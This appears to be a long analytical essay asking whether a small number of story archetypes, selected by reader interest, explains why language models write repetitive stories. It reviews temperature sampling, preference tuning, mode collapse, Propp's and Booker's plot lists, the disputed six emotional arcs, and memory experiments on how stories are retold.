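# Do a Few Story Archetypes, Selected by Reader Interest, Mean That Generative Models Will Write Derivative Stories?

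## What is the argument, and what would have to be true for it to work?

A story archetype, or story form, is an abstract pattern that many different stories share, such as a quest or a fall followed by a rise. The form leaves open the story's content, meaning its people, places, events, order of telling, ending and wording. Critics and folklorists have drawn up short lists of such forms for more than a century, and some believe that writers cannot avoid using them. Christopher Booker, who counted seven basic plots, thought it "virtually impossible for any storyteller ever entirely to break away from them". *Stories in Formaldehyde* (The Millions, 2020), an essay on the history of these lists, quotes Booker but dismisses his theories as neither very correct nor very useful. The essay expresses enjoyment of plot lists in general, but objects that they erase whatever makes a story distinct.

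People now apply the old idea to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write stories on request, and the stories look alike. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by typing "Write a story" or one of four near-identical requests. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of them, so two stories drawn at random would both contain one about a quarter of the time. In the sample the paper prints, a small Google model wrote about Elias, a keeper for forty years, who tends a captured nebula at the top of an obsidian tower.

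If human stories follow a few archetypes because people like those archetypes, then a generative model that learns from human stories and is adjusted until people like its output should end up telling the same few stories.

### The argument in four steps

1. Story forms are few.
2. These forms survive because audiences prefer them. People remember, retell, buy and reprint the stories that interest them, a process known as cultural selection.
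3. Language models learn from the survivors, and developers then tune the models on human approval, which selects for reader interest a second time.
4. So what the models write converges on derivative stories, ones that add little to the stories that already exist.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several authors hold parts of it, but none of those discussed here sets out all of it. Jockers comes closest, in *The Seductive Allure of Generative AI for Storytelling*. He is a literary scholar who traced the emotional rises and falls of thousands of novels and, with Jodie Archer, found that some shapes are more common among bestsellers than in fiction at large. In his account, a model that writes fiction recombines structures that publishing markets and readers' expectations have already shaped. If writers then rely on models trained mainly on successful books, "patterns reinforce patterns".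 His version includes most of the argument, but it makes the last part conditional and leaves out tuning on human approval.

In *AI STORIES*, a research proposal to the European Research Council, Rettberg (2023) hypothesized that narrative archetypes in the training data structure what models write. She accepts something like the third step but rejects the usual version of the first, because she argues for forms that belong to particular cultures rather than universal archetypes. She fears that one culture's forms will make the others less distinct.

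### How a language model writes a story

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate text, a program samples a token, drawing it at random according to those probabilities, then adds it to the end and repeats. The program generated the whole story about Elias this way, one token at a time, with no outline unless the model wrote one first.

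The probabilities start out as raw scores. Call the score of token *i* u_i. The program converts scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

where τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through a toy case with four words whose scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Suppose that a model answering "Write a story" has reached the point of naming its hero, and that those four scores belong to four names:

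| Temperature | Elias | Mara | Tom | Ngozi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

A low temperature can cause sameness, making nearly every hero Elias. At a high temperature the names come out almost evenly, but so does everything else, including words that make no sense in the sentence. Raising the temperature also fails to fix sameness when the scores are far apart. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on prompts where every option should come out equally often, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. The gap between scores exceeded 14 on some of these prompts. A gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one at temperature 1, and still about 1,100 to one at temperature 2. Users also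 can't always change the temperature. Pozo Ramos notes in *temperature* that Anthropic's programming interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

The scores come from training, which has several stages. Pretraining produces a base model by having it predict each next token in an enormous corpus, mostly text from the web. At each position the model receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over the corpus, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If one fictional keeper in fifty is named Elias, the model does best by giving the name a probability of 2%. A model that always predicted Elias would be penalized heavily on the other forty-nine. Pretraining therefore rewards matching the distribution of human writing, including rare things,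 although a model that learns imperfectly may still lose some of them.

A base model given the prompt "Write a story." treats it as the start of a document and may continue with the next exercise on a school worksheet. Anthropic says in its documentation that such models are not inherently good at following instructions. Developers fix this with post-training, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still predicts the next token, but now on pairs of a prompt and a good response, such as a request for a story followed by a story. The second is preference tuning. Raters, or a model standing in for them, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen response more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a separate reward model that predicts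 the raters' choices, while direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the pairs directly. Some recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a fixed rule checks the answer instead of a rater.

Mode collapse is a model's tendency to give a few typical outputs where many would be valid. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older family of generators, some of which grew more repetitive the longer they trained. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) applied it to fiction, using 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. The newest, gpt-3.5-turbo, kept using the names Amara, Rachel and Mary even when the prompt specified a quite different kind of author. Hamilton suspected too much alignment training, but the models also differed in other ways, and the study could not separate the causes. The term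 is used here only for the behaviour, because its cause is in dispute.

### What each step needs

The claim that there are few story forms requires a way of counting them that doesn't depend on how abstractly the critic describes the stories. The claim that these forms survived because they interested readers is true only if readers preferred the forms themselves. If readers kept a story for its jokes or its heroine, its form survived because it was part of that story.

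Most of the text a model trains on was never selected by audiences over generations, which weakens the claim that models learn from the stories that survived. Hamilton and Mimno examined the training data of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of the roughly 3.89 billion documents in its pretraining corpus, 33 million were labeled "Literature", which is under 1%. Literature's share of the words may well be higher because novels are long, but most of the corpus is ordinary web text. The argument also treats a rater's approval as more of the same selection that keeps a folk tale alive, but picking the better of two chatbot answers is rather different from retelling a story to one's child.

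Even with all of this granted, two gaps remain.

One gap in the argument is between having few forms and having few stories. The French writer Raymond Queneau published ten sonnets whose lines the reader can swap, so a single form with ten choices for each of fourteen lines gives 10^14 poems. A quest leaves far more open than a sonnet does. But a machine able to print any of these poems could still print the same one every time. The variety of a model's stories depends on how probability is spread over the possible stories, and the number of forms doesn't determine that.

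The small number of archetypes doesn't explain two kinds of repetition in model output. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. They found overwhelmingly one plot, in which a protagonist lives in or comes home to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving tradition and organising a community event. If humanity has seven plots and the model uses one, the scarcity of human plots cannot explain why the model doesn't use the other six. The lighthouse stories also repeat content such as names, which no theory of archetypes predicts. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in Hamilton and Mimno's sample as in a corpus of 2,700 contemporary novels.

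The other gap is between selection by readers and loss of variety. Selection removes variety only if it keeps favouring the same thing. Readers lose interest in a kind of story they have met often, and this satiation could lead audiences to favour variety. Someone who has just finished a lighthouse story, for example, may want anything but another. Preference tuning has no obvious counterpart. A rater who compares two answers to "Write a story" sees only those two stories, and picks the lighthouse one if it is better written. The same thing can happen in a thousand separate comparisons, each of them reasonable, without anyone seeing the thousand lighthouse stories together. If that is how the sameness arises, it comes from the way developers collect human approval and has little to do with archetypes.

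### The same premises, the opposite conclusion

Many writers have agreed that stories draw on a small number of forms but reached a different conclusion. In his lecture *Cybernetics and Ghosts*, the Italian novelist Calvino (1967) described folk tales as assemblies of prefabricated parts and concluded that the parts allow "unlimited combinations, permutations, and transformations". He thought writers were "already writing machines", at least when the writing was going well, and said he found the idea a relief. Later in the lecture he argued against himself, saying that literature is also a struggle to say what the available words cannot. He reconciled the two views by proposing that a machine can run through every permutation, but a permutation becomes poetry only through its effect on a person with an unconscious and a history.

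Korga's recent blog post, *The Myth of the Blank Page*, gives a popular version of the argument. It cites Jung, Propp, Campbell and Booker, concludes that human creativity is recombination under constraint, and infers that people fear AI for doing what they do themselves. The post is not an authority on any of the four, but its inference is as sound as the pessimistic one, because anyone who calls a model's stories derivative on the grounds that story forms are few must say the same of Tolstoy's.

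So the pessimist must also show that people and models differ in a way that matters for variety. Programmable Mutter's *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung* compares models with the Yugoslav epic singers studied by the scholar Albert Lord, who built very long songs from stock formulas and scenes. The essay finds the likeness close but says the two differ in intention and audience. A singer who sees his listeners growing restless changes or shortens the tale. Rettberg's proposal points out that people rebel against, parody and remix archetypes. In a footnote, Jockers grants for the sake of argument that humans may also be probabilistic word generators, but replies that each is a separate one, "not a hive mind".

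Intention might explain why one human story means more than one generated story, but it is little help in predicting how much a thousand stories will differ. The point about separate generators implies that a thousand people writing about the same quest will produce more varied stories than a thousand requests to a model, because each person draws on a different history and the requests all draw on one set of probabilities.

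### Human writers as the control group

Human writers work under the same supposed archetypes as models, so they are the control group for any claim about models. If the archetypes alone made models' stories similar, people given the same task would write stories that are about as similar. If people's stories vary more, then either something besides the archetypes contributes to the similarity, or models follow the archetypes more closely than people do, which would also need explaining.

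The argument needs a comparison between models and people given the same prompt. Twenty thousand model answers to "Write a story" will look monotonous beside a library, but the library's writers weren't all given that prompt. A fair control would be thousands of people each answering it once. Having one writer answer it thousands of times, with no memory of earlier attempts, would test a different question and is impossible in practice. Rettberg and Wigers state that human stories are far more diverse than their 11,800 generated ones, and they are probably right, but they collected stories only from the model. They also concede that Hallmark films were very homogeneous long before AI.

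In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a tighter control. They cut off each of 3,353 human stories at 40, 60, 80 and 90% of its length and had four successive versions of one OLMo model write the rest: the base model, then the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They compared these continuations with the human author's own ending. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it, so differences between the base and SFT versions could reflect the change in prompt as well as the change in training.

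Their human stories also varied a good deal. An emotion classifier found surprise, curiosity or conflict in about 41% of sentences from *The New Yorker*, against 26.5% in stories from guided writing workshops and 23.2% in stories from an open website. How models measure up therefore depends a good deal on which human stories they are compared with. A model that scored 25% would look flat beside the magazine but normal beside the website. Models can also be compared with past writers. Heuser (2025), in *Cultural Collapse*, compared more than 15,000 generated poems with the historical record and found the models more formulaic than the poets of any period, though that result concerns verse, where rhyme is easy to count, rather than stories.

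## Are there really only a few kinds of story?

Published counts of the basic kinds of story run from one to more than two thousand. The compilers had mostly read the same sorts of story, so the disagreement comes from what they chose to count.

### What the lists count

In *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928), the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp counted the actions in a hundred Russian wonder tales (folk tales with magic in them), ignoring who did each one and with what. In one tale a tsar gives the hero an eagle, in another an old man gives him a horse, and either gift carries him to another kingdom. Propp treated these as the same action. He found 31 such actions, which he called functions, including a prohibition, its violation, a villain's crime, a magical gift, a fight and a wedding. A tale can omit many functions, but those it includes come in a fixed order. He also found seven character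 roles, such as villain, helper and donor, and concluded that all the tales shared one structure. His book therefore supports a count of 31, seven or one, depending on whether we count functions, roles or structures.

The American mythologist Joseph Campbell argued in *The Hero with a Thousand Faces* (1949) that the world's myths share one underlying story, in which a hero leaves home, goes through trials in a strange world and returns with something of value. Georges Polti, a French critic, counted 36 dramatic situations, a number he credited to the eighteenth-century playwright Carlo Gozzi. Some situations are narrow, such as "rivalry of kinsmen", and a play can contain several.

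Christopher Booker sorted stories by their whole plots into seven types: overcoming the monster, rags to riches, the quest, voyage and return, comedy, tragedy and rebirth. *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes* (Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues, 2016) surveys such lists before making its own, and notes that Booker allows an unhappy version of every plot besides tragedy, which would bring his total to thirteen if those versions were counted separately.

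Folklorists have a more practical reason to classify tales, since they need to find them in archives. The Aarne–Thompson–Uther index assigns a number to each tale type, which is a specific plot that collectors have recorded in many versions.

| Scheme | What it counts | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell | The hero's journey | 1 |
| Foster-Harris | Patterns of plot: happy ending, unhappy ending, tragedy | 3 |
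| Booker | Whole plots | 7 |
| Tobias | "Master plots" | 20 |
| Propp | Actions in Russian wonder tales | 31 |
| Polti | Dramatic situations | 36 |
| Aarne–Thompson–Uther | Tale types | over 2,000 |

### Where does Cinderella go?

In the folklorists' index, *Cinderella* is type 510A. A stepfamily mistreats the heroine, she gets magical help, she meets a prince, and he identifies her by a shoe. Type 510B is a separate type, in which the heroine's father wants to marry her, so she runs away and works in disguise in a palace. Booker would put both heroines under rags to riches, together with Aladdin.

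In a master's thesis that the University of Chicago rejected, the novelist Kurt Vonnegut proposed plotting a character's fortune against time. Elkins's *The Shapes of Stories* describes his line for *Cinderella*, which starts low, with Cinderella miserable because she can't go to the ball, climbs when the fairy godmother appears, drops at midnight and rises again when the prince finds her. Vonnegut noticed that the origin story of Christianity has much the same shape.

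All three classifications are correct. Whether Cinderella is most similar to a tale about a princess hiding from her father, to Aladdin, or to the New Testament depends on how much of the story the scheme leaves out. A scheme that records details such as the shoe needs thousands of types, one that records only whether the heroine's luck rises or falls needs a handful, and one that records only that something changes for somebody needs one.

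If all types are equally common, picking one of Booker's seven plots takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits of information. Picking one of Polti's 36 situations takes 5.2 bits, and picking one of 2,000 tale types takes 11. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English prose carries around one bit per letter, so a thousand-word story carries roughly 5,000 bits. Booker's label therefore provides less than a thousandth of the information in the story. Much of the rest is wording rather than events, but even a very detailed plot index leaves nearly all of the story unspecified.

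Critics of plot lists usually object that the plots are too abstract. Electric Literature's *The One Underlying Substance of All Story Structure Models* criticizes the television producer John Yorke's argument that all stories are the same. Yorke starts with a plot in which a monster threatens a community until one man kills it. To fit his examples, the monster has to include a fire and a capsized ship, and the man can be an entire cast, which leaves a plot in which some people struggle with something dangerous. The essay quotes the critic Freddie deBoer, who complains that people who call two stories the same never name a difference that would change their minds.

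DeBoer's complaint is fair against Yorke and mostly fair against Booker, but it doesn't apply to Propp. Propp claimed that functions come in a fixed order, so a wonder tale that put the wedding before the villain's crime would count against him. His claim could be proved wrong because he limited it to Russian wonder tales and never offered it as a theory of the novel.

Campbell's scheme has a different problem, because writers have learned from it. Elkins notes that George Lucas credited Campbell with helping him finish the draft of *Star Wars*, and that creative writing classes now teach a "story circle" popularised by the screenwriter Dan Harmon. A recent film that fits the hero's journey is weak evidence that all stories do, because the screenwriter may have followed it deliberately.

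### Six arcs from 1,327 books

A computer could in principle count the kinds of story without a critic's judgement, and Vonnegut said there was no reason not to feed his story shapes into one. Reagan and colleagues, a group mostly at the University of Vermont, did roughly that. They started with about 50,000 books in Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright texts, and narrowed them to 1,327. They kept English books of 20,000 to 100,000 words that the Library of Congress classes as fiction and that had more than 40 downloads, and dropped any with words like "poems" in the title.

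To measure mood they used a dictionary in which paid online workers had rated thousands of words for happiness. The score of a passage is the average rating of its words,

h = Σ h(w) f(w) / Σ f(w)

where h(w) is the rating of word w and f(w) is the number of times it occurs. They computed this score for a window of 10,000 words, slid the window along and computed it again, until they had a curve for the whole book, its emotional arc. The window has to be long because, as they acknowledge, dictionary methods usually do worse than chance on single sentences.

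They then looked for common shapes in three ways. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of principal component analysis, finds the curve that accounts for as much of the variation among the books as possible, then the curve that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. It represents the arc of each book as a weighted sum of these curves, called modes:

arc(t) ≈ w₁v₁(t) + w₂v₂(t) + w₃v₃(t) + …

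The first mode rises throughout, the second falls and then rises, and the third rises, falls and rises. A negative weight turns a mode upside down, so three modes make six arcs. The first mode accounted for 30% of the variance, and the first twelve together accounted for 80%.

Their second method, hierarchical clustering, starts with every book as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that add the least variance when combined. The third, a self-organizing map, starts with a grid of 64 random curves. For each book, it finds the most similar curve and shifts that curve and its neighbours on the grid slightly toward the book's shape. It repeats this until similar books end up in the same region of the grid.

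The figures below come from Reagan's doctoral dissertation, *Towards a Science of Human Stories* (2017). The second column shows the share of books closest to each arc in the SVD, and the downloads are for those same groups.

| Arc | Share (SVD) | Share (clustering) | Median downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy (fall) | 30.7% | 32% | 83 |
| Icarus (rise, fall) | 12.9% | – | 97 |
| Man in a hole (fall, rise) | 11.2% | 30% | 76 |
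| Oedipus (fall, rise, fall) | 10.5% | 31% | 94 |
| Rags to riches (rise) | 10.0% | 5% | 80 |
| Cinderella (rise, fall, rise) | 5.5% | – | 89 |
| Two holes in a row (fall, rise, fall, rise) | 5.0% | – | 105.5 |

The three methods agree less than the paper implies when it concludes that they give strong support to six core arcs. The shares reported for clustering cover only four arcs, and the self-organizing map produced five. Cinderella, the most famous of Vonnegut's shapes, is missing from both. It appears only in the SVD, where every arc automatically comes with its mirror image. The estimates of how common the arcs are also differ, with man in a hole at 11% by one method and 30% by another. About a fifth of the books fit some other shape better than any of the six.

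### Do readers prefer the common arcs?

Reagan and colleagues found that the most common arcs were not the most popular, though one might expect them to be if audiences kept the arcs they liked. Falling arcs made up almost a third of the books but had a median of 83 downloads, while the 66 books whose arcs fell and rose twice had a median of 105.5. The researchers list this shape, along with Icarus and Oedipus, as the most successful, and infer that readers' emotional experience strongly affects how stories spread.

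The figures are too unstable to support this. An earlier version of the paper, posted in June 2016, covered 1,737 books with at least 150 downloads each. The falling arc was again the most common, but it also had the highest median downloads of any group, 337.5. That version nevertheless described other arcs as the most successful, based on their mean downloads, which a few very popular books had raised. The digital historian Ben Schmidt objected in *Plot arceology 2016* (Sapping Attention, 2016) that the medians were roughly the same. The published version uses medians and a new set of books, and its ranking is different. Downloads from Project Gutenberg also reflect school reading lists and famous authors, so they are a poor measure of whether readers like a shape.

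### Would any drifting line give the same six?

To test whether the six arcs came from the stories or from their method, Reagan and colleagues ran the same analysis on two kinds of meaningless text. They made "word salad" by shuffling the words of each book, and "nonsense" by generating text in which each word depends only on the one before it. The meaningless books gave much weaker patterns. Their arcs had 45% of the variance of the real ones, and the last merger in the clustering joined groups at a distance of 1,400, compared with 7,000 for real books.

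So real books differ from shuffled ones, but shuffling destroys the continuity of mood from page to page as well as the plot. In a real book, one gloomy page usually follows another because a funeral or a battle goes on for a while. The mood could drift like this with no overall design, as in a random walk, where each value is the last one plus a random step. Schmidt compared the test to claiming that you can predict the stock market because prices are more regular than random digits.

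A random walk matters here because of what principal component analysis does to it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the result. If a walk in many dimensions has n steps, its position along the kth component at step t is

√(2λ_k / n) · cos(πkt / n)

where λ_k is the variance term for that component. Many separate walks, one for each book, behave like the many dimensions of a single walk. With k = 1 the cosine falls from beginning to end. With k = 2 it falls and rises, and with k = 3 it falls, rises and falls. Those are tragedy, man in a hole and Oedipus. Upside down, they are rags to riches, Icarus and Cinderella. With k = 4 the curve is two holes in a row, the next shape in the table.

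Smooth signals in general, not just random walks, produce wave-like components even when they contain no waves. The neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn demonstrated this in work on brain recordings, which Dyer and Kording discuss in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023). Others had already raised the same objection to story arcs. In *Emotional Arcs and Random Diffusion* (2017), the Kolář lab at UCT Prague recognised the curves from work on the movement of large molecules, where the same effect occurs.

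The most thorough version came from Scott Enderle's *A Plot of Brownian Noise*, a response to the June 2016 text. Enderle generated 2,000 random walks and ran the SVD on them. The resulting curves were almost identical to the published modes, and clustering gave seven groups with similar shapes. He also imitated the contrast between real books and word salad by dividing his random walks by ten, which shrank the distances between clusters by about the same factor. He did not try to reproduce the self-organizing map.

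Enderle also worried about the sliding window, which makes any text look smoother than it is because neighbouring windows share most of their words. He tested this on white noise, in which each value is independent of the last. With a window one twentieth of the length of the series, the noise was still recognisable. A window of one fifth turned the first six curves into waves, but not the next six. With a window of one half, he could no longer tell the result from a random walk. The published study used a 10,000-word window, which covers a tenth of the longest books and half of the shortest.

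In his dissertation, Reagan replies that random walks are not a sensible comparison, because the right null model is a text without a plot and the singular values of a random walk are arbitrary. He is right that one can scale a random walk to any size. But the claim about six arcs is about shapes, and the components of a random walk are cosines at any size.

The number six is suspicious even without this mathematics. ArtsJournal carries the observation that someone asked to list the ways a plot can rise and fall would probably come up with these six. A line that may turn at most m times has 2(m + 1) possible shapes, because it can start upward or downward and turn zero to m times. A maximum of one turn gives four shapes, two turns give six, and three give eight. Reagan and colleagues in effect stopped at two turns, although the first shape they left out fits nearly as many books as the Cinderella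 shape does.

Two of the published figures suggest that fiction is not a random walk. A symmetrical walk would rise as often as it fell, but 407 books fitted the falling arc and only 133 the rising one. Either English fiction in Project Gutenberg tends to darken as it goes on, or only its vocabulary does. Also, the kth component of a long random walk accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, but in the books the first component accounted for only 30%. The books' moods seem to return to the middle more than a random walk would, though a series like that would still produce wave-like components.

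Random processes produce cosines, but the Kolář lab's post cautions that non-random ones can too, and that people may simply like stories with that shape. Enderle tried to test for this by hiding three fixed, irregular curves in random walks. The SVD picked up the irregularities at once, and nothing similar appears in the modes from real books. This is evidence against hidden plots with distinctive shapes, but it doesn't rule out plots that really are smooth waves. The study leaves open whether stories have a natural number of arcs, and it gives no good reason to think the number is six.

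### What does the line measure?

The argument over arcs started in 2015 with Matthew Jockers, the literary scholar who found certain shapes among bestsellers. That year he released syuzhet, a program that scores the sentiment of each sentence in a novel and smooths the scores into a curve. He reported six, or possibly seven, basic plots.

Annie Swafford, a digital humanities scholar, found faults in both the scoring and the smoothing. According to The Paris Review's *Man in Hole II*, in her tests the program rated "I am extremely happy today" and "There is no happiness left in me" as equally positive. Jockers answered that no current method of detecting sentiment was especially reliable. Long windows reduce the effect of random errors of this kind, since the errors partly cancel, but they don't correct for irony sustained over hundreds of pages.

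The smoothing used a Fourier transform, which builds a curve from repeating waves, and kept only the slowest ones. Enderle recounts that when Swafford replaced the last third of a book's scores with a flat line, the smoothed curve barely changed. Jockers defended this by saying the method had recovered the information Swafford had removed. The filter also distorts any story that starts in misery and ends in happiness, such as rags to riches, because waves that repeat over the length of a book must end at the height where they began. *sentiment trajectories* (2015), a blog post, agrees with much of the criticism and suggests keeping the curves as a visualization trick for approaching a text afresh.

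Enderle later pointed out that Jockers's smoothing would be justified if sentiment in novels wandered at random, because slow waves are the best way to summarise a random walk. But then the novels would have no basic plots for Jockers to find.

Even with better scoring, it would be unclear whose happiness the line records. The computer scientist Jacob Eisenstein asked whether positive sentiment meant that things were going well for the protagonist, the fictional world or the reader. Vonnegut's axis was good and ill fortune, which can differ from the sentiment of the words, since a cheerful narrator can describe a catastrophe. Reagan and colleagues also say that an emotional arc is not a plot. For example, they class the seven-book *Harry Potter* series as a story about killing a monster, but concede that nobody could readily infer this from the arc they drew for the last book.

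Tests of the curves have had mixed results. David Bamman, who studies literature with computers, paid readers to rate every scene of *Romeo and Juliet*, and Elkins reports that the literary scholar Ted Underwood found a good match between their ratings and syuzhet's curve. But Underwood also wrote, in a comment on Schmidt's post, that he had casually tried to separate Shakespeare's comedies from his tragedies by their sentiment and got no significant result. If we can't tell from a play's arc whether it is a comedy, it is hard to see how we could tell which of seven plots it has.

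The arcs may not be specific to stories. When Schmidt checked 50 random texts from the June 2016 collection, 18 were nonfiction, 12 were collections of several works, and only 20 were single stories. A volume of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* was one of the best examples of rags to riches, and a work by Kant was among the closest fits to man in a hole. Reagan and colleagues used a better filter for the published version and got the same six arcs, which suggests that the result is stable but also that it may not be about fiction. Elkins, who is sympathetic to the method, has found structure of this kind in judicial opinions and financial news.

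Later work has raised doubts about how reliable the curves are. Chun (2021), in *SentimentArcs*, ran 34 sentiment models on 25 long narratives and found that the most advanced models of the time were often unstable and did worse than simpler ones. Elkins, who worked with him, compares the models to different readers in a room. She concludes that many stories share a shape once their curves are smoothed, but that each has a unique pattern in its details. *Three Stage Narrative Analysis* (2025) nevertheless still presents the agreement of the three methods as broad support for the six arcs.

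Schmidt thought researchers were wrong to look for common plots in the sentiment of novels. He suggested that novels are perhaps the least coherent narrative form and that sentiment is less important than tension. A television procedural goes from crime to punishment or from disease to cure, without any one character's fortunes rising or falling. He expected film and television to follow one or a few narratives more closely than novels do, partly because of commercial pressure and the influence of Campbell's popularisers.

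### Outside English

The arc studies provide little evidence about humanity in general. Reagan and colleagues used only books in English. Of the 25 works in Chun's collection, 15 are by British authors and six by Americans. He and Elkins kept to English because the models performed unevenly in other languages.

Folklorists have also found close matches between stories from distant cultures. A famous example is the story of Ye Xian, from a ninth-century Chinese collection, which closely resembles *Cinderella*. Ye Xian has a cruel stepmother, a magical fish and a golden shoe that leads a king to her. But people may have carried the story across Asia, in which case the likeness shows that one plot spread widely rather than that separate cultures kept inventing it.

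Evidence for a universal form would have to come from traditions that had little contact with each other. In the 1960s the American folklorist Alan Dundes applied a version of Propp's method to the tales of Native North Americans. He found recurring sequences too, but many were far shorter than those in the Russian tales. In the simplest, someone lacks something, such as food, fire or a missing relative, and then gets it. That pattern may well be universal, but it is so abstract that even a writer trying to be original could hardly avoid it.

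## Does reader interest select stories, and does it favour the familiar?

Suppose three villages all tell of a mistreated girl who loses a shoe and marries a prince. If the people in each village heard many stories and kept asking for this one, the similarity comes from cultural selection. If the villagers' ancestors lived together and took the tale with them when they separated, it comes from common descent, which could happen even if nobody liked this tale more than others. The similarity could also come from cultural attraction, if the villages started with different stories and tellers who half remembered them filled the gaps with what they expected a story to contain, such as a prince, until the stories became alike.

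Only selection supports the claim that story forms survive because audiences prefer them. The preference has to be for the form itself, but it can be weak, because its effect compounds. If each generation passes on one tale 5% more often than another, the ratio between the two grows about elevenfold in fifty generations.

### What people remember

A story in an oral tradition disappears when nobody remembers it, so psychologists have mostly looked for selection in memory. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the classic experiments in *Remembering* (1932). In his method of serial reproduction, one person reads a story and writes it out from memory, the next person reads that version and does the same, and so on. He also had people recall the same story several times. His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that his readers found strange. When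 they retold it, they changed the order of events, added causes they felt were missing and left out what didn't fit.

Bartlett also found that folk tales were more memorable than newspaper reports or scientific texts. Little and Dunstone (2025), in *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, find this unsurprising, because folk tales have had millennia to adapt to human minds. That would be selection, but we can't tell from this comparison what people were selecting, because a folk tale differs from a scientific text in its characters, vocabulary and subject as well as its form.

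A recent experiment by Alaoui-Soce and Tamir (2026), *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, comes closer to isolating the form. It used a 758-word story that follows the plot of *Cinderella*, in which Sara, a high-school student, works to win a science fair and with it a place at university. In a second version, Sara earns a scholarship in the first few lines and then, as an organiser of the fair, tries to get recognition for someone from her old neighbourhood. The two versions had many similar events and were almost the same in length and reading difficulty, but only the first had a plot readers were likely to know. Of the 55 Americans in the final sample, 27 read the *Cinderella* version and 28 read the other. Each wrote the story out from memory that day and on each of the next four days.

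The similarity score for two texts is the share of sentences that have a counterpart in the other text, multiplied by the correlation between the orders in which those sentences appear. Retellings of the *Cinderella* version had an average similarity of 0.23 to the original, against 0.16 for the unfamiliar version. By the fifth day they also differed less from one another, with a spread of 0.070, against 0.104, on a map that places similar texts close together.

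People remembered the familiar plot more faithfully, and their recollections of it varied less. But the difference in variation only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the whole result depends on one pair of stories. The rewriting also changed more than familiarity. A story whose heroine gets what she wants in the opening lines may be less interesting, and Alaoui-Soce and Tamir grant that readers may remember a story better because they enjoy it more.

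Their experiments also bear on cultural attraction. Over the five days, retellings of the unfamiliar version did not drift towards *Cinderella*, as they should have if readers' expectations pulled every story that way. The two sets of retellings occupied separate parts of the map. Another group read the *Cinderella* version with its sentences in random order. Their retellings were more similar to the unscrambled story, which they had never seen, than to the scrambled text they read on the first day. This is a kind of attraction, but it may not have depended on knowing *Cinderella*, since readers could work out from the events themselves that Sara enters the science fair before she wins it.

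Even if people remembered familiar stories much better, the argument would be circular. Alaoui-Soce and Tamir describe a feedback loop in which common stories teach people what to expect, people remember stories that meet those expectations, and the common stories stay common. This loop preserves the forms a culture already has, but it doesn't explain how *Cinderella* became one of them, which they leave open, or why there should be seven forms rather than seventy. Familiarity also depends on the audience, since Western readers who meet more stories from another culture distort them less.

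Other experiments find large effects on memory, but mostly from a story's content. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) played two invented creation stories to 163 people in Britain and the United States. Each person heard one story in a prestigious accent and the other in a less prestigious one, then repeated as much as they could. Each story contained about 270 statements. Listeners recalled 14% of the statements overall, but 34% of those in which something broke the rules of biology. After adjustment for other influences, the odds of recalling such a statement were 7.6 times as high. Statements involving negative emotions, social relations or survival were also recalled better. A prestigious accent raised the odds of recall by only 16%.

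In an earlier experiment that Little and Dunstone describe, people remembered a story more accurately if it involved an interaction between at least two characters. A scandal between them improved recall no more than one person asking another for directions.

Quests and tragedies can both include a talking tree or leave it out. If people remember talking trees especially well, tales from many places could come to share them without any selection among plots. Berl and colleagues also found that the influences they measured together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in recall, so why people remembered some statements and forgot others remains mostly unexplained.

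Bartlett's work suggests that retelling makes stories more typical, because his readers explained away whatever was odd. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* (Breithaupt, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested this with three short stories, each with seven possible endings that ranged from dull to bizarre. In the main experiment, 635 people passed the stories along chains of three. By the end of a chain, the text had shrunk by more than three quarters, only 23.5% of the details were left, and 31% of the retellings had lost the original ending altogether.

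Retelling preserved the stories' surprise much better than their facts. Other people rated how surprising the stories were, and their ratings of the final versions correlated with those of the originals at 0.69, 0.86 and 0.93 for the three stories. Surprise may have dropped slightly at the first retelling, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but it didn't drop after that. Some chains replaced a surprising ending with a different one that was also fairly surprising, although this effect was weaker and less consistent. Retellers apparently try to produce the effect that the story had on them, and a surprising story needn't become a cliché as it is retold.

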